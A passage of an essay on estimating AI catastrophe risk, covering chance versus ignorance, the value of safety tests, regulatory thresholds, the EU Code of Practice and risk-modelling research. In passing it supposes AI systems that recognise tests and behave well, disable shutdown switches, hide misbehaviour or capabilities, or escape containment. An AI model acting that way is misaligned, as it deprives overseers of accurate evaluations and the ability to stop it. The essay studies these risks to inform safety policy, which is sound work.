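Now suppose that the 5% is pure chance at launch. Every system of this type is the same, and disaster depends on luck that no one could foresee by examining the system. The system therefore passes the test, and the risk is still 5%.

How much the company should pay for the test depends on whether the 5% is chance or ignorance. Suppose a launch brings $10 billion in benefits and a disaster would cost $300 billion. Without a test, the expected loss is 5% of $300 billion, or $15 billion, so the company shouldn't launch. The test is worth nothing if the 5% is chance, but if it is ignorance, the company can run the test and launch only if the AI passes. The expected benefit is then 0.96 × $10 billion and the expected loss is 0.01 × $300 billion, for a net gain of $6.6 billion, so the company should pay at most that much for the test.

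A test is also worth nothing if its result can't change the decision. With these costs, the company should launch only if the risk is below 3.3%. If dangerous systems often recognised the test and behaved well, the test might catch only 30% of them. A pass would then still leave a risk of 3.6%, so the company would keep the system off the market whether it passed or failed.

Most real risks combine chance and ignorance. One earlier forecaster's 5% estimate combined a 4% credence that a system was immediately fatal with a 1.04% chance of disaster in the first month if it was not. A pass on the original test would lower the total to about 1.9%, and a pass on a perfect test would still leave 1.04%.

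If the risk is pure chance at launch, delaying the launch by a year only postpones the danger. A delay can reduce risk that comes from ignorance, but only if somebody uses the year to learn something. Research with a 50% chance of producing the test above would be worth up to $3.3 billion to the company, minus the cost of waiting. The case for pausing AI development to reduce risk is therefore much stronger if the pause comes with research that could change people's minds.

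Safeguards can reduce a risk that comes from pure chance even when tests can't. A shutdown switch that stops four disasters in five, whatever their cause, would cut a 5% chance to 1%. If the 5% is instead a credence that the system has harmful aims, the switch reduces the risk only if it would work on a system with those aims. A switch that worked perfectly on harmless systems, but that a dangerous system could always disable, would leave the risk at 5%. Developers should therefore judge a safeguard by how well it would work on a dangerous system.

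### One in a billion hours

Regulators in some industries set an acceptable frequency of disaster, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, would like regulators to be able to set such thresholds for AI. The thresholds AI companies use now mostly concern what a model can do, not how often it would cause harm. Numerical forecasts are also easier to check. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and no increase appears, its makers know they must explain the error, but almost any result could be consistent with a forecast of "significant" damage.

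To get such numbers, Murray and colleagues break a scenario into steps, ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each step, and combine the answers in a simulation. This can support a statement such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Expected annual damage depends on how often attacks happen and succeed, and the 90% is how sure the analysts are that it will exceed $1 billion, much like Kaplan and Garrick's probability of frequency. The team has tested the method mainly on cyberattacks, which happen often enough to have a rate. They also intend it for loss of control, where almost every input would be a judgement.

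An aviation-style threshold would need a different unit for AI. A million copies of a model running all year would total about 8.8 billion hours, so a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow about nine a year. If all AI systems were instead counted as one, the same limit would allow one catastrophe in about 114,000 years, or a probability of about 0.09% per century. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38% for extinction by AI by 2100, so by their estimate AI would fail that standard.

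A harder question is how to count ignorance. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system would cause a catastrophe only once in 100 billion hours. The other 1% is a credence that the system has harmful aims and would cause one in every 1,000 hours. The assessor is then 99% confident that the system meets the limit of one in a billion. But the expected rate is

0.01 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000 per hour

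which is 10,000 times the limit. A regulator who asks for 99% confidence would approve the system, and one who applies the limit to the expected rate would reject it. To satisfy the second regulator, the assessor would have to bring the credence in harmful aims down to about one in a million. Present evidence about the aims of AI models comes nowhere near that.

Touzet and colleagues describe how aviation and nuclear regulators combine probability targets with requirements that a design either meets or fails. An aircraft must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rare that is. A reactor's designers must show that its core would survive a sudden loss of coolant even if the most important safety system failed at the same time.

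Requirements like these suit risks that come from ignorance, because engineers assume the bad case instead of estimating its probability. But they cover only cases somebody has thought of. The Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979 involved a chain of equipment failures and human errors that engineers had struggled to predict with this kind of analysis. After the accident, the nuclear industry used probabilities much more.

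Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI but say that the guarantees can't be given for current models, because nobody designed the models' internal parts. They therefore want research into systems that engineers could prove safe. Until such systems exist, a regulator could apply a pass-or-fail requirement to a model's surroundings. The regulator would assume that the model has harmful aims and require the developer to show that it still couldn't escape. The developer would still have to judge what the model might be able to do.

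### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's Code of Practice on the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, and it sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

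Companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk from a model, including loss of control. They may use a probability distribution, a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate", so a rating like Anthropic's "low" is in an acceptable format. The rules don't require a company to say how much of a probability is chance and how much is ignorance, but it must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model.

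Companies must also define measurable risk levels based on what models can do, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. CSET points out that each company decides how much risk is acceptable but must set its criteria in advance, so it can't relax them just before a release.

The Code deals with ignorance mainly by requiring a "safety margin". The margin must allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, capabilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that someone gets around. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. The European Commission also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess.

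Companies could easily count the same doubt twice. In the invented example based on Anthropic's report, the risk was 0.02% if models couldn't hide misbehaviour, and 0.08% after allowing for a 10% credence that they could. A company that compares 0.02% with its limit needs a margin for the possibility that models can hide misbehaviour, but if it uses 0.08%, it has already included that possibility and needs a margin only for whatever its calculation left out, unless it also wants to be averse to unknown odds. Regulators can't tell which kind of estimate a company has used unless it shows how it reached the figure.

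### Open problems in modelling AI risk

The Code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts don't agree on what that is. Lohn co-wrote the paper, which was published in September and draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

Thresholds are harder to apply when a risk model can leave out scenarios, because its total may be only a lower bound on the real risk. A lower bound is good enough for comparing two safeguards, but a regulator who wants to know whether a system is below a limit needs an upper bound. An upper bound is especially difficult to get for loss of control, because there are no past cases to show what a complete set of scenarios would contain.

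Researchers also can't check AI risk models against results the way insurers can check flood models against flood records. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can run a trial to measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers and compare the result with the model's assumption. A similar trial for loss of control would be harder to design, because the system might have reason to hide what it can do.

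The workshop's participants expected the field to need several risk models built on different assumptions, as in climate science and weather forecasting. Suppose three equally credible models give the risk of losing control as 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their average, 3.7%, is the figure to use for a single choice that can't wait. The hundredfold spread shows that finding out which model's assumptions are right could be very valuable. The same safeguard may also reduce the risk most in all three models, even though their estimates differ, and that may be all a government needs to know to choose between safeguards. Similar estimates would be reassuring only if the models didn't share a mistaken assumption.

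Jackson and colleagues recommend that developers disclose their assumptions and evidence, and that independent organisations check the models. They also propose recording the evidence and confidence behind each assumption. If an experiment proved an assumption wrong, the people who maintain the model would know which numbers to change.
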